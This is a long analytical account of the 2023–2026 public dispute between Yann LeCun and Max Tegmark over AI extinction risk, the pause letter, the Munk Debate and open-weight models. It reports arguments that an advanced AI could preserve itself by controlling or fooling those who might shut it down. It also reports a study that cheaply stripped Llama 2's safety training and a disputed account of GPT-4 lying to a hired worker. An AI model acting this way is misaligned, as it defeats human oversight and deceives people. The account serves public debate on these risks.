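# The dispute between Yann LeCun and Max Tegmark over AI extinction risk, pausing and open models

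## The pause letter of March 2023 and the first exchanges

Yann LeCun and Max Tegmark argued publicly during 2023 and 2024 about whether advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, and what companies and governments should do about that risk. LeCun, a computer scientist, thought the danger was remote and the proposed remedies were harmful. Tegmark, a physicist, thought the danger was near and wanted work on the most powerful systems to stop until someone could show how to make them safe. They argued on Twitter (now X), in essays and interviews, and once in a live debate. The dispute began with an open letter that Tegmark's institute published in March 2023.

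LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook, and a professor at New York University. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. As LeCun and Manyika (2026) recount in *Learning Abstractions*, the three won it for their research on deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks that are the basis of almost all current AI. Meta was building language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It was also moving towards open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. LeCun and Tegmark usually call these "open source".

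Tegmark taught physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and led the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he had co-founded to study how powerful technologies might help or harm humanity. Its main concern was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of damage from which humanity could never recover. Neither man was disinterested, since LeCun's employer had a financial stake in AI research and Tegmark ran the organisation that wanted part of that research to stop.

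LeCun had already given his opinion before the letter, in a half-joking Facebook post of 2016 that called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and put any risk of one at least a few decades off. He wrote that machines taking over the world would require a whole series of stupid engineering mistakes, which he compared to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no off switch and no brakes. Muehlhauser (2016) answered the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*.

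### What the letter asked

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, with independent audits, strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked legislators for new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

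The letter presented its reasons as a series of questions about risks of very different severity. The questions were whether machines should flood the world's information channels with propaganda, whether they should take over all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and whether people should build nonhuman minds that might one day replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. The body of the letter never uses the word "extinction". According to the letter, laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control, and unelected technology executives should not decide such matters alone.

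The proposed pause was narrower than much of the reaction suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, explained that the organisers were not asking for a halt to all AI research, or to the use of systems already on the market. The letter's threshold for which systems to pause was vague. Yao (2023), in *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI*, reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed because he agreed with the letter's spirit, though he was not sure what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

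Yao counted nearly 1,200 signatures by 30 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, but none from OpenAI. The total later reached 31,810. Bengio's signature mattered most for the argument with LeCun. The two had shared a Turing Award for the same body of work, and now disagreed about whether to slow that work down. Bengio's institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

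### LeCun's refusal

The institute did not check signatures at first, and LeCun's name briefly appeared on the list. He corrected this on Twitter: "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise." Yao noted that LeCun later deleted the post. In April, LeCun explained his position more fully in "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", a YouTube broadcast with Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

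According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun's first reaction was that the letter smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He supported regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs, cars and aeroplanes. He opposed regulating research and development, which he said would only reduce the knowledge people need to make the technology better and safer. Yet later in the same conversation he said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development and no longer research. If so, a pause on training GPT-4's successors would have mostly affected products in development, and his objection was that the state should act when a product is released rather than when training begins, as the signatories wanted.

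He also compared the pause to resistance to the printing press. In his telling, the Catholic Church warned that the press would destroy society, and in a sense it did, because it let people read the Bible for themselves, which led to Protestantism and a couple of centuries of religious war. But the press also spread science, rationalism and democracy, he said, and the Ottoman Empire, which stopped it, became an intellectual backwater. LeCun said AI would also amplify human intelligence and asked why anyone would want to stop it.

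The Ottoman half of LeCun's printing comparison is stronger than the European half because it shows that restraint has drawbacks, which the letter barely discusses. In Europe, the benefits of printing went to the descendants of people who had lived through the religious wars, but Tegmark was worried about extinction, which would leave no descendants. The fact that people survived terrible damage from one technology does not show that they will survive the damage from the next.

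LeCun's political position rested on a judgement about how far off human-level AI was. He had no doubt that AI would equal or surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, probably within a few decades. But he said that GPT-4 had only a superficial grasp of reality and that people mistook its fluency for intelligence. He considered it premature to talk about making human-level AI safe until somebody had a blueprint for a machine with at least a chance of reaching that level, because nobody can design safety features for a machine that does not exist.

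LeCun expected alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, to be manageable once the blueprint arrived. He thought it very unlikely that people would be smart enough to build superintelligent machines but not smart enough to give them good objectives. He also argued that humans want to dominate because they are a social species, and that a designed system would have no such drive unless someone put it there.

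Ng's objections were more practical. He estimated that human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4*, and did not see how a six-month pause would help over that period, while it would delay useful work in health care and education. He also rejected a precedent that supporters of the pause liked, the 1975 Asilomar conference at which biologists agreed on containment rules for recombinant DNA, because no government can call back an escaped pathogen, but it can order a company to shut down its servers. And he did not think it was "practical or implementable" to ask laboratories to slow down when companies and countries were competing so hard.

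An audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun answered that if a small trial revealed real rather than imagined harm, the company should stop deploying that product. He said engineers had made cars and aircraft safe this way, one correction after another. Most of his position depends on his claim that there is "no intrinsic qualitative difference" between AI and earlier technologies.

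### The exchange of April 2023

Tegmark disputed that claim in an essay of 25 April, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). He likened the public response to AI to the 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, in which scientists with a workable plan to deflect an asteroid lose out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists and people who deny that the asteroid exists. Citing a 2022 survey, he wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. That figure measures opinion about a kind of machine that none of the respondents had seen, but it does show that the worry had spread well beyond Tegmark's own circle.

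The essay argues that intelligence is information processing, whether carbon or silicon does it, so machines can reach human level. Since humans design AI, a machine at that level could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The mathematician Irving J. Good had called this an "intelligence explosion" decades earlier. Tegmark reasoned that without people in the loop, each round of improvement might take weeks or hours instead of the years human research takes. The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks.

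Such a machine would not have to hate anyone. Humans drove the West African black rhino to extinction because they were cleverer than the rhinos and had other uses for the animals' habitat and horns. Tegmark argued that almost any open-ended goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. The rhino example bears on LeCun's point about domination, because humans did not need to want to rule over rhinos to wipe them out. It does not refute LeCun's other point, that designers can choose the objectives. To that, Tegmark replied that alignment researchers, including himself, had so far failed to produce a plan anyone could trust and needed more time.

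LeCun and Tegmark agreed more about language models than their tone suggests. Tegmark also thought it naive to expect that training ever larger language models was the fastest way to superintelligence. He pointed out that Einstein's brain beat GPT-4 at physics with far less data and 12 watts of power, and argued that better designs must therefore exist and that machines might find them. LeCun's case against language models, even if entirely right, therefore does not refute Tegmark's main argument.

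LeCun answered Tegmark on Twitter that month. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (Leong, 2023) reproduces much of the reply. LeCun wrote that worrying about aligning superhuman AI now was like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expected AI to become safe through "iterative refinement". Getting it slightly wrong might hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes had, but would not "wipe out humanity". He said it was premature and most likely false to call the problem unsolvable, though he did not claim that solving it would be easy. Until they had a halfway credible design to examine, they were "discussing the sex of angels", a phrase for idle theological dispute. At worst, he added, people would find no way to make such machines safe and so would not deploy them.

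In his last remark, LeCun predicts that people will see the threat and stop, which is different from claiming that there is no threat. He can accept that superhuman AI might be lethal, and he concedes in his reply that people might not know how to make a particular machine safe. But for his argument to hold, the danger must become apparent while it is still small enough to survive, and everyone in a position to build the machine must then hold back.

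The turbojet comparison assumes the first of these. Aircraft designers could learn from crashes because each crash left the rest of the world intact. LeCun used the comparison again in a later TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, and the editors inserted a note that aviation's trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. How much warning people would get with AI depends on the time between a credible design and a dangerous machine. If that is decades, as LeCun supposed, waiting for the design does little harm. Tegmark cited a forecasting site where the predicted gap between human-level AI and superintelligence was under a year, though in April 2023 neither he nor LeCun had much evidence for his number. On Tegmark's timetable, the safety work has to come before the design.

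LeCun more or less took it for granted that everyone would hold back from building unsafe AI. At a press event in Paris that June, covered by Taylor (2023) in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, he said, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". Tegmark contradicts this in his essay, writing "No player can pause alone", and Ng had supplied the reason when he called a slowdown impractical among competing firms. LeCun could fairly answer that a demonstrated danger would move companies and regulators in a way that a hypothetical one had not. But Ng's objection to the pause is hard to reconcile with LeCun's assurance about stopping. If competition makes a six-month halt unworkable, it will also put pressure on a company that has found something alarming in a product its rivals are about to match.

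LeCun was arguing the same week with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades. LeCun offered corporate law as a model, since societies already use it to keep powerful collective entities in line. The blogger Zvi preserved the exchange and called LeCun's position "Obvious Nonsense", noting that one early corporation, the East India Company, had raised armies and taken over a large part of the world. That is a good counterexample, but Zvi also read LeCun as promising zero risk. LeCun made a milder claim in his posts, describing a hard engineering problem that he expected people to solve.

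### What became of the pause

No laboratory paused. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reported Musk's remark in June that he had never expected anyone to. Tegmark said much the same in September. He told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately said they wanted a pause but were "trapped in this race to the bottom against each other". He still considered the letter a success because it had made fear of AI respectable: the US Senate had questioned technology executives, and the British government had called a safety summit for November. Instead of a six-month pause, he now wanted a halt on more powerful models until they could meet agreed safety standards, and he expected the work of agreeing on those standards to produce the pause.

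Tegmark's Future of Life Institute went further in autumn 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, which has no time limit. Its signatories, 134,015 by the institute's count, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This addresses the complaint that the six months proposed in the 2023 letter were negligible compared with decades of research. It addresses Ng's point about competition only by relying on governments from the start. A broader Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026, opposing the replacement of people by machines and the concentration of power.

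In June 2026 LeCun, who had left Meta by then, was still arguing by analogy with the printing press. At the VivaTech fair in Paris that month, he used the analogy against the US government, which was blocking foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him as accepting limits for safety's sake but not "blocking the spread of knowledge". He again mentioned the Church and the Ottoman Empire there, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In a keynote at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he spoke of "medieval obscurantism", where in 2023 he had said "obscurantism".

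## The Munk Debate of June 2023 on whether AI is an existential threat

LeCun and Tegmark debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" on 22 June 2023 at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The event was part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after hearing both sides. Tickets sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Tegmark spoke for the resolution with Bengio, and LeCun spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies AI and cognitive science.

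Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, and then all four argued freely for about 40 minutes before their closing statements. This account comes from *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), a review by Karl von Wendt, a viewer who sided with Tegmark and called himself "heavily biased". The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed the four separately before the event, and The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published the transcript.

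LeCun and Mitchell opposed the resolution for different reasons. LeCun expected machines to reach and surpass human-level intelligence, and thought engineers could make them safe. Mitchell thought such machines were too remote to worry about. A listener who found LeCun far too optimistic about safety could still vote with him if Mitchell persuaded them that such machines were far off. The two positions are also in tension, since Mitchell's reason for not worrying would no longer hold if LeCun's research succeeded.

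### Tegmark's case

Tegmark began with the growing power of technology. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of von Wendt's review recalled him going from sticks to guns to bombs, which could kill dozens, hundreds and millions of people respectively. He said that the damage AI could do was "also growing exponentially", according to a Canadian Press report on infonews.ca, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI* (2023). People usually make a technology safe by having accidents and fixing what caused them, which works only if enough people survive the worst accident. If accidents keep getting worse, this method must fail at some point, and Tegmark thought superhuman AI lay past that point. This was his answer to the "iterative refinement" that LeCun had defended on Twitter in April.

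The argument explains why trial and error has a limit, but it does not show that AI will reach it. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that Tegmark talked about AI's "blast radius" without explaining credibly how AI would kill everyone. Tegmark did describe three routes to disaster in some detail in his interview with Griffiths.

One scenario was a machine with the wrong goal, which Tegmark compared to people who cut down rainforest to make money and, as a by-product, wiped out species that lived there. Mitchell replied on stage that a machine could not be smarter than humans in every respect and still "lack any common sense understanding of humans", and that nobody would give unchecked autonomy and resources to a machine that lacked it. Her reply rebuts the old story of a machine that takes an instruction too literally, but not the case of a machine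 that understands what people want and pursues something else. Von Wendt gave the human example of people who know that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce, yet use contraception anyway.

Tegmark's next worry was malicious use, since even an AI that always obeys its owner is dangerous if the owner, like a mass shooter, wants to kill as many people as possible. On stage he suggested that AI could research more powerful bioweapons. Bengio thought that once such systems were powerful and easily accessible, it was "almost certain" that somebody would give them instructions leading to a major catastrophe, whether out of malice or misunderstanding.

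LeCun answered that good people are more numerous and better funded than bad ones, so they will have the more powerful AI. His example was social media, where companies already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. But a moderation system can miss some posts and still be useful, because one post does limited damage, while a single engineered pathogen might do far more. Defenders would have to make and distribute a vaccine faster than the disease spread, and better AI would speed up only part of that work. They would also need to control their own AI. However, a would-be mass murderer with a brilliant adviser still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and Tegmark did not explain how the adviser would supply those.

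The last route doesn't require an AI that disobeys or an owner who means harm. Tegmark called it the most obvious of the three and said it got remarkably little discussion. He argued that superhuman AI would by definition do every job better than people, so companies that kept human workers would lose to companies that replaced them. Companies with human chief executives would also lose out to those run by AI, followed by armies with human generals and finally countries with human governments. People would then no longer be in control or needed for anything.

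According to von Wendt's summary, LeCun replied that AI would always be docile and would make people stronger. This misses the point, because Tegmark's scenario could happen even if all the machines were docile. Mitchell gave a better answer when she told Griffiths that AI would not become capable and autonomous enough in the near future to replace everything people do. Her answer only postpones the problem, though a long delay would give people time to change the rules of competition. Tegmark is vague about how his scenario ends, saying only that being unneeded and powerless "could end badly". But he did not need to show that everyone would die, because a permanent loss of control might also count as an existential risk.

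Tegmark wanted developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them, as drug companies must. He said that biotech companies in the 1950s also asked the public to trust them, until their medicines had killed so many people that policymakers created the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But the FDA already existed by then, and since 1938 American law had required evidence of safety before a drug went on sale. Legislators passed that law after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. This history supports LeCun's side fairly well, because legislators learned from a disaster that most people survived.

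The drug comparison also leaves open when a company must prove that its system is safe. A company can invent a drug and test it in the laboratory before proving that it is safe to sell. LeCun already accepted rules of that kind for AI products. To justify stopping training, as the pause letter had asked, Tegmark also needed to argue that a superhuman machine might be dangerous before it went on sale.

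### LeCun's case

LeCun told Griffiths that AI safety was "just another engineering problem", and repeated his turbojet comparison, this time using 1930 instead of 1920. He said engineers had put enormous resources into making jet engines reliable, and he expected AI to need a "difficult, arduous engineering project" too.

He also rejected the idea that superhuman AI might arrive by surprise. He said that AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas) "is not going to just emerge" and that people would have to build it deliberately. They would start with machines much less intelligent than humans, run them in a sandbox (a computer environment sealed off from the outside world) where they could switch them off, and gradually make them smarter. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a short post on the forum LessWrong, says he expects progress from mouse-level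 to human-level intelligence and beyond, and finds nothing reckless in the plan.

This is the strongest part of LeCun's case, because it gives people many chances to notice a problem while it is small. But it depends on each step being small, and on a weak machine's behaviour in the sandbox being a good guide to a stronger machine's behaviour outside it. LeCun himself gave some reason to doubt this when he said in the same interview that very large language models have properties that are "somewhat unexpected but not entirely surprising". Bengio had changed his mind about the danger because of recent advances, which he said came from more computing power and data, not new science. If scale alone can add abilities that nobody planned, engineers can build a machine deliberately and still not know what it will be able to do.

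LeCun now offered a precedent for his assurance that people would stop if they could not make the technology safe. In the 1950s, engineers seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, then abandoned them as too dangerous. But drivers already had petrol cars, and no country fell behind its rivals for lack of nuclear ones. In the same decade, governments built thousands of nuclear weapons, despite knowing the danger, because their rivals were building them. How far LeCun's precedent applies to AI depends on how much of an advantage people expect from having it first.

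He also said that companies have no incentive to build dangerous machines, since people will not want them. The AI researcher David Krueger replied, in a comment on von Wendt's review, that safety from extinction is a common good, so companies will supply too little of it. With turbojets, a passenger who distrusts an airline can fly with another one, and the first airline loses the fare. But nobody can opt out of a danger to the whole species, and the company responsible would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

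LeCun added examples from primates to his earlier argument about social species and the wish to dominate. He said that baboons and chimpanzees live in hierarchies and compete for rank, while orangutans are intelligent but have no desire to dominate anyone. He also said that the smartest humans generally aren't the ones who want to lead, which he thought international politics showed.

Bengio replied, as Tegmark had argued in his April essay, that almost any goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself. Controlling its surroundings would help it survive, and that includes controlling the people who might switch it off, perhaps by pleasing or fooling them. The machine would not need to desire survival, just as a chess program protects its king only because it cannot win without one. LeCun's example of orangutans shows that intelligence can exist without a drive for status, but it does not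 rebut Bengio's argument. To do that, LeCun needed to show that designers could reliably rule out harmful plans. He proposed to rule them out with objective-driven AI, a design with built-in safety constraints.

One argument on stage was that intelligence is a tool and not good in itself, since a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse. The debaters also considered whether one of Tegmark's students might become a new Hitler. Teaching is a fair comparison for AI, since teachers give powerful knowledge to strangers every year without checking their characters. Society copes partly because a bad student is still one person of ordinary human ability, and many others are just as clever and can resist. Teachers also know from long experience how students tend to turn out, while nobody had such experience with superhuman machines.

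### Mitchell's doubts

Mitchell based her case on what AI systems lacked in 2023. She told Griffiths that humans learn about the world by living in it and acting on it from infancy, and that much of what they learn never appears in writing. Language models learn passively from text, so she did not think they could have the same kind of knowledge. She also said they had no desires or agency of their own.

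The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about being visually impaired. Mitchell looked into the story and found that the model was much less independent than it implied. GPT-4 could not access the web, and a human had guided it with prompts, suggested using the hiring site TaskRabbit, and typed everything in.

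Little of this applies to machines with a different design. Mitchell accepted that she could not say what AI would be like in 500 years, and the resolution set no date. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with Tegmark's side, made this complaint about all four debaters in *Munk AI debate* (Byrnes, 2023). If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, he wrote, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. Mitchell's argument is relevant to how urgent the problem is, and therefore to Tegmark's demand for a pause.

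Her second argument, which did not depend on dates, was that modern societies have many layers of institutions and technology that protect them from sudden shocks, and that an attacker with AI would have to get through them all. This is a good reason to expect most attacks to fall short of extinction. It is a weaker reason to rule out a gradual loss of control, in which the institutions themselves hand decisions over to AI.

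### How large a risk counts as a threat

Tegmark said his side was only arguing that the risk was "not zero percent", while LeCun called it "negligible". *Munk Debate on AI* points out that the two statements are compatible. A risk of one in a billion is above zero, but most people would call it negligible.

According to von Wendt, LeCun compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. Von Wendt took Tegmark to believe that the risk from AI was above 10 percent, in line with the survey Tegmark had cited in April. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction amounts to 80 expected deaths, and a 10 percent chance amounts to 800 million.

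Von Wendt does not say what period the asteroid figure covers. In a comment under his own post, Byrnes cited an estimate from *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, that the chance of extinction from a natural asteroid or comet is about 1 in a million over the next century. That is about 1 in 100 million per year, so Tegmark's number makes sense as an annual one. Over a century, it comes to 8,000 expected deaths, a hundred-thousandth of the 800 million. These figures count only people now alive. Counting future generations would make the loss from extinction much larger, whatever its probability.

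Such percentages are easy to misreport. Von Wendt first listed Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 percent, but Bengio wrote in to correct him. The figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

Byrnes noticed that the two sides also disagreed about what to include in the estimate. LeCun argued that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem. Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fire, which rarely spreads through whole cities today, but only because fire departments and building codes stop it. A fire chief who concluded that fire was no threat would be mistaken. Bengio made a similar point on stage when he told LeCun that proposing solutions to the safety problem "means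 that there is a problem".

Byrnes thought this added only a little to the confusion, but it makes a large difference to the numbers. Suppose advanced AI would have a 1 percent chance of causing extinction this century if nobody did safety work. To reduce that to the asteroid risk of 1 in a million, safety work would have to prevent extinction in all but 1 of every 10,000 cases where it would otherwise occur. If the starting risk were 50 percent, safety work could fail in only 1 of every 500,000 such cases. LeCun had no grounds for that much confidence in his own design. He told Griffiths that it was a potential solution "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works."

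LeCun might reply that the starting risk was never as high as 1 percent. Byrnes parodied this view by pointing out that humanity would go extinct if everyone jumped off a cliff at the same moment, but that nobody needs a law or a research field to prevent this, because people do not behave like that. He thought LeCun expected ordinary human behaviour and institutions to prevent AI extinction in roughly the same way, without special effort. The parody is a little unfair to LeCun, who expected decades of arduous engineering, but it shows what he would have to believe for his asteroid comparison to be right.

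Mitchell complained that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as disinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that by this logic climate change distracts from obesity, and obesity from something else. One of his readers objected that public attention is limited and that people should set priorities. They should, but whether extinction deserves a high priority depends on whether its probability is nearer to 10 percent or to one in a million.

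### The vote

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the resolution, 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Afterward, 64 percent still supported the resolution, which Tegmark and Bengio had defended, and 36 percent opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records the three-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell because the series judges the teams by how far opinion moves.

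The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers emailed ballots to the audience afterwards. Von Wendt first saw a result of 61 to 39, which the organisers later replaced with 64 to 36. That three-point difference is as large as the shift in opinion that supposedly took place during the debate. During a show of hands in the hall, von Wendt counted the people visible behind the stage and found close to a tie.

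Nobody has said how many people returned their ballots. Even a random sample of 1,000 audience members would have a margin of error of about three points either way, as large as the swing. The respondents were probably not a random sample, because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer an email.

Munk Debates (2023) stated that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but the vote totals show only the net change. If 20 percent had switched from yes to no and 17 percent from no to yes, the totals would have been the same. The result is reasonable evidence that neither team won over a large part of the hall, but it is too weak to show which team argued better. Von Wendt suggested that Mitchell's dismissiveness helped LeCun by making him look like the moderate on stage. That may be so, but the shift this would explain may not have happened.

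## Open models and regulation, from Llama 2 to the end of 2024

Less than a month after the Munk Debate, Meta released its language model Llama 2 for anyone to download. Over the next year, LeCun and Tegmark argued about whether companies should give such models away. LeCun thought that rules against open models would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, and considered that a worse danger than anything Tegmark had described at the debate.

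### What Meta released

Meta announced the first Llama in February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Researchers had to apply for the weights and agree not to use them commercially, but within about a week somebody posted them online. LeCun later wrote that the surge of interest in the first version convinced Meta's leaders that the benefits of releasing Llama 2 openly would far outweigh the risks.

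Llama 2 followed on 18 July, free for research and business, but any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta, and nobody could use Llama 2's output to improve a competing language model. Programmers usually reserve the term "open source" for software that anyone may use for any purpose, so Llama 2 does not really qualify. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 342*, contrasted Llama 2's "significant usage restrictions" with the terms of Mistral 7B. The French startup Mistral released that model in the autumn under a standard open-source licence, by tweeting a download link.

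A licence does little to restrain someone who means harm. A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, where it can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model where the company cannot monitor it. They can also fine-tune it (train it a little further on examples they choose) until it answers requests it was trained to refuse. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a mid-sized Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 and left its general abilities intact. Zvi concluded in *AI 37 Moving Too Fast* that safety testers should examine an open model together with every fairly cheap modification of it, because the developer is releasing all of them. Meta cannot delete the copies people already have, even if it publishes a safer version.

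Supporters of open weights like them for the same reasons. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes them as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, free from a company's changing rules.

### The exchange of October 2023

LeCun discussed regulation with the *Financial Times* that October, before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape, for their own benefit, the rules meant to restrain them. He blamed leading firms' "superiority complex", their belief that only they could develop AI safely.

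On 29 October, Tegmark challenged LeCun on X to "make arguments rather than acronyms", in a post that the news site DailyAI reproduces. He also thanked the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission for realising that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the case for existential risk. Among the people who had made that case, he listed Alan Turing, Hinton and Bengio, but also the leaders of three of Meta's rivals: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

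LeCun replied the same day that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. If they succeeded, he wrote, a small number of companies would control AI, which would be the real catastrophe. He also complained that Tegmark wrote as if AI were a natural phenomenon and not something people build. According to the summary of the post in The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he thought calls to regulate research implied that AI developers were incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil.

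This defence of developers is in tension with LeCun's attack on three of their bosses. He might reply that even a greedy executive does not want to die, but Tegmark had blamed competition between companies rather than a wish to die.

Tegmark asked LeCun again why he believed AI would not kill everyone, saying that this question was separate from the one about open source, and LeCun wrote a second reply. On 31 October Hinton joined in and objected to Andrew Ng's suggestion that big technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to hurt open-source competitors. Hinton said he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit that theory. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted research "under lock and key". Hinton also mocked the argument from the Munk Debate that good people would have the stronger AI, proposing that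 "we open source nuclear weapons too".

LeCun boasted that day that at least one big technology company was releasing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". On 1 November he repeated his objection to regulating research, this time singling out "arbitrary limits on computation levels". Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that set such a threshold at 10^26 calculations. Companies could exceed it but had to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests.

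Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said, and LeCun soon granted that Hassabis, at least, was sincere. His charge of regulatory capture still stood, because a sincere belief can be good for business. But a company can also profit from a warning that is true, so the charge is a good reason to read the proposed rules carefully, not evidence about how likely extinction is.

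### The argument for openness

LeCun expected AI assistants to handle nearly everything people do online and to become "the repository of all human knowledge and culture" (quoted in Tangermann, *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*). He thought a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what everyone else reads and hears if they owned those assistants. He wanted people all over the world to help train the assistants, as volunteers write Wikipedia, and thought this would work only if the models were open.

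This is a good argument for having capable open models, but it doesn't require companies to release every model. A Senegalese school could adapt an assistant to its own languages and history without needing one that could help design a virus. Tegmark's side has a similar problem, because if governments let only a few approved companies build the most powerful systems, those companies might gain more power over everyone else than any company has ever had. That should also concern anyone worried about a permanent loss of control.

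LeCun also claimed that openness makes AI safer, as it does with operating systems, because more people can find the flaws. But users install a repaired operating system because they want to be safe, while a criminal who has a dangerous model will keep the old copy. The argument works better for research, and Tegmark's own work supports it. That October he and Wes Gurnee published *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, which examines how Llama 2 stores information about places and dates. They could look inside the model because Meta had released its weights.

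Tegmark objected that open models could be misused. He told The Guardian in September that dangerous technology should not be open source, whether it was a bioweapon or software. LeCun doubted that language models were dangerous in this way. He argued that a model might save a would-be attacker a little time over a search engine but could not do the difficult laboratory work. His argument was reasonable for Llama 2, but it does not justify releasing a much more capable model. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, imagined such a model, an AI that could set up its own biological laboratory (O'Brien, 2023, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*).

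It is also unclear how LeCun's rule of regulating products but not research applies to open weights. Publishing them resembles publishing a scientific paper, but it also gives a working model to anyone who wants it. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, compared models to the programming language C (quoted in Willison, 2023). Criminals write malware in C, and governments ban the malware, not the language. But a good enough model might supply the skill to write malware, which C does not.

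### Whether extinction risk is a separate question

Tegmark was right that the danger of superhuman AI does not depend on who may download it. A private laboratory could lose control of its own AI, and companies could replace human managers as easily with AI rented from OpenAI as with AI they download.

But LeCun's case for openness depends heavily on the danger being small. In April 2023 he had relied on companies to withdraw a harmful product, and Ng on governments to order servers shut down. Neither remedy works after a company has released the weights, since by then thousands of people may be running the model on their own computers. Someone who supports releasing ever stronger models must therefore believe either that testers will find any serious danger beforehand or that there will never be one. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* lists Meta among the companies that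 signed a non-binding agreement at Bletchley to let governments test models before release.

Tegmark also could not separate the question of a pause from that of open models in practice, because a pause that binds three or four laboratories achieves much less if one of them has already published a model that everyone else can keep improving.

### How many researchers shared the fear

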